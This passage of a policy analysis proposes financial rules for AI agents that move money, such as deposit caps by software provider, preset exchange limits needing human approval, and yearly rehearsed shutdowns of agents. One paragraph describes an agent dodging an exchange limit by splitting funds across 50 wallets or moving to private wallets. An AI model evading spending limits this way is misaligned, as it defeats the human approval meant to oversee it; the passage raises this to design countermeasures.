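| Separate customer money | Financial regulators, at payment providers and platforms | What customers are owed, against what the firm holds for them | *AgentBank*, in part |
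| Reports on debts and shared suppliers | Supervisors, at platforms and large users | Loans between platforms; work that depends on the same model | Inference; Nagaraj and Lee want less dependence on any single model |
| Rehearsed shutdown | Industry regulators, at firms that use agents | How much work the firm can do without agents, and for how long | Inference |
| Preset limit on currency exchange | Payment providers and exchanges | Money leaving per owner, compared with normal use | Inference; Tomašev and colleagues propose human oversight |

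The cap needs the biggest change. At Silvergate, the customers' industry was a good guide to which deposits might leave together, but with agents, the software may matter more. A bank might have 500 business customers across 30 industries, with each customer holding 0.1 per cent of its deposits and no industry near a 20 per cent cap. If all 500 used the same program to manage their cash, that program could move half of the bank's deposits at once. A supervisor would need to know who or what decides to withdraw the money, and banks do not normally record that. Customers could name their cash-management provider when they open an account, and the bank could report the total deposits managed by each provider.

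The backing for agents' balances would have to be available at any hour, because an agent can send money whenever the payment system is open. A bank whose customers are people can often expect few payments on a Sunday. Government bonds would count as backing only if the bank had already arranged to borrow against them at night and at weekends. This makes the rule more expensive for agents' balances than for ordinary deposits, although the sums are small so far.

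The case for a preset limit on exchange is also stronger with agents than it was with crypto customers, because agents could act within minutes. Tomašev and colleagues want some human oversight of such exchanges, but they note that people often cannot oversee agents in real time, so safeguards have to be in place beforehand. An automatic limit could meet both needs. For example, a payment provider might let an agent that normally spends $200 a day exchange up to $1,000 without approval, but hold a request for $50,000 until a person approves it. Purchases of data for a few cents would not reach the limit.

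An agent could get round this by splitting its money among 50 wallets, each below the limit. To prevent that, the provider would have to apply the limit to all of an owner's wallets combined, which requires knowing who owns each one. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to carry verifiable credentials, digital proofs that others can check, as a basis for trust. Credentials that tied each wallet to a responsible person or firm would make the limit enforceable. But anyone can hold stablecoins in a private wallet without identifying themselves, so strict limits at regulated providers might push agents towards private wallets. Regulators could watch for this waterbed effect by comparing payments through regulated providers with all payments on the ledger.

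The failures of 2022 tested the rehearsed shutdown less than any other rule, because so few outsiders depended on crypto. Aquilina, Cornelli and colleagues come close to this rule when they say they think any company that used crypto's shared ledgers to manage its supplies should be able to withstand an outage of the ledger. The same standard would suit a wholesaler that uses agents to place its orders. Its regulator could require it to switch the agents off for a day each year and record how many orders its staff completed, how many it moved to another supplier's agents, and how many it missed.

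If the staff completed 70 per cent of the orders and a second supplier handled 20 per cent, the wholesaler would know that an outage put a tenth of its orders at risk. It could also see whether that share was growing from year to year. The second supplier should not run on the same model or cloud service as the first, or both might stop together. The test requires a day of slower work and wages for people who can still do the job by hand. That may be too much for a small shop, but a hospital or a payroll company has a stronger reason to run it. Tomašev and colleagues similarly expect the rules to differ by sector, with high-risk sectors perhaps testing agents in a sealed environment before letting them deal with the outside world.
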